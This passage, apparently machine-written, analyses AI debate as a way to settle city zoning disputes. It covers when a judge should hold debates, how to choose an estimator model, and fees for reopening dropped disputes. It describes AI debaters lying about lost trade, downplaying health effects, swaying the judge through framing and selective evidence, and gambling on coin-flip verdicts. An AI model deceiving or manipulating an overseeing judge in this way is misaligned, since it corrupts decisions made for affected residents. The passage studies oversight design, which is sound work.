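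An estimate would have to be quite precise to settle which disputes to drop. Suppose the estimated probability of lost trade is between 0.15 and 0.35. A perfectly accurate debate would be worth between 0.345 and 0.805, so the judge should hold it at either end of the range. An 80% accurate debate would be worth nothing at 0.15 and 0.42 at 0.35, so the choice depends on whether the true probability is above 0.20. The judge could then hold the debate if its average value over the range exceeds its cost. For the 80% accurate debate on lost trade, the average is about 0.21, which exceeds the cost, so the judge would hold it.

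The estimator may also have less information than the debaters. Giving it their arguments would supply the evidence they have found, but would also let them influence it through framing and selective evidence. One compromise is to take its probability before the debate as a baseline and ask the debaters to justify any departure with evidence that the judge can check. The city should use a model from a different developer than the debaters', because models from the same developer are likely to share errors, as two runs of one model do.

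### Paying to reopen a dispute

The last remedy lets either side pay for a debate that the judge has dropped. Shops would lose 4 a year if the zone took their trade. With a 0.25 chance of that and an 80% accurate judge, a reopened debate would save them 0.25 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.8 on average, so they would pay 0.1 for it. The supporter's lie about trade would then fail even if no one detected it.

A fee also discourages pointless disputes, since a debater who expects to learn nothing useful won't pay it. But it doesn't stop a debater who wants to gamble. If the judge guesses on the tax revenue dispute, the opponent can pay 0.1 for an even chance of stopping the zone, while the city loses 0.35 on average. A reopened debate should therefore have to meet the same accuracy test as any other.

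Money is a poor measure of who deserves a hearing, because a retail chain can reopen disputes that a corner shop can't afford. Refunding the fee when the verdict changes the city's choice would help, but in the trade dispute that happens only 35% of the time, so the shop would still lose 0.065 on average. AI debaters don't have this problem, because developers can give both sides the same number of points to spend.

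Some of the people with the most at stake will never pay to reopen a dispute. If a debater has played down the zone's health effect, the losers are patients the zone would have kept out of hospital, and none of them knows they are in that group. The city would have to reopen that dispute on their behalf.
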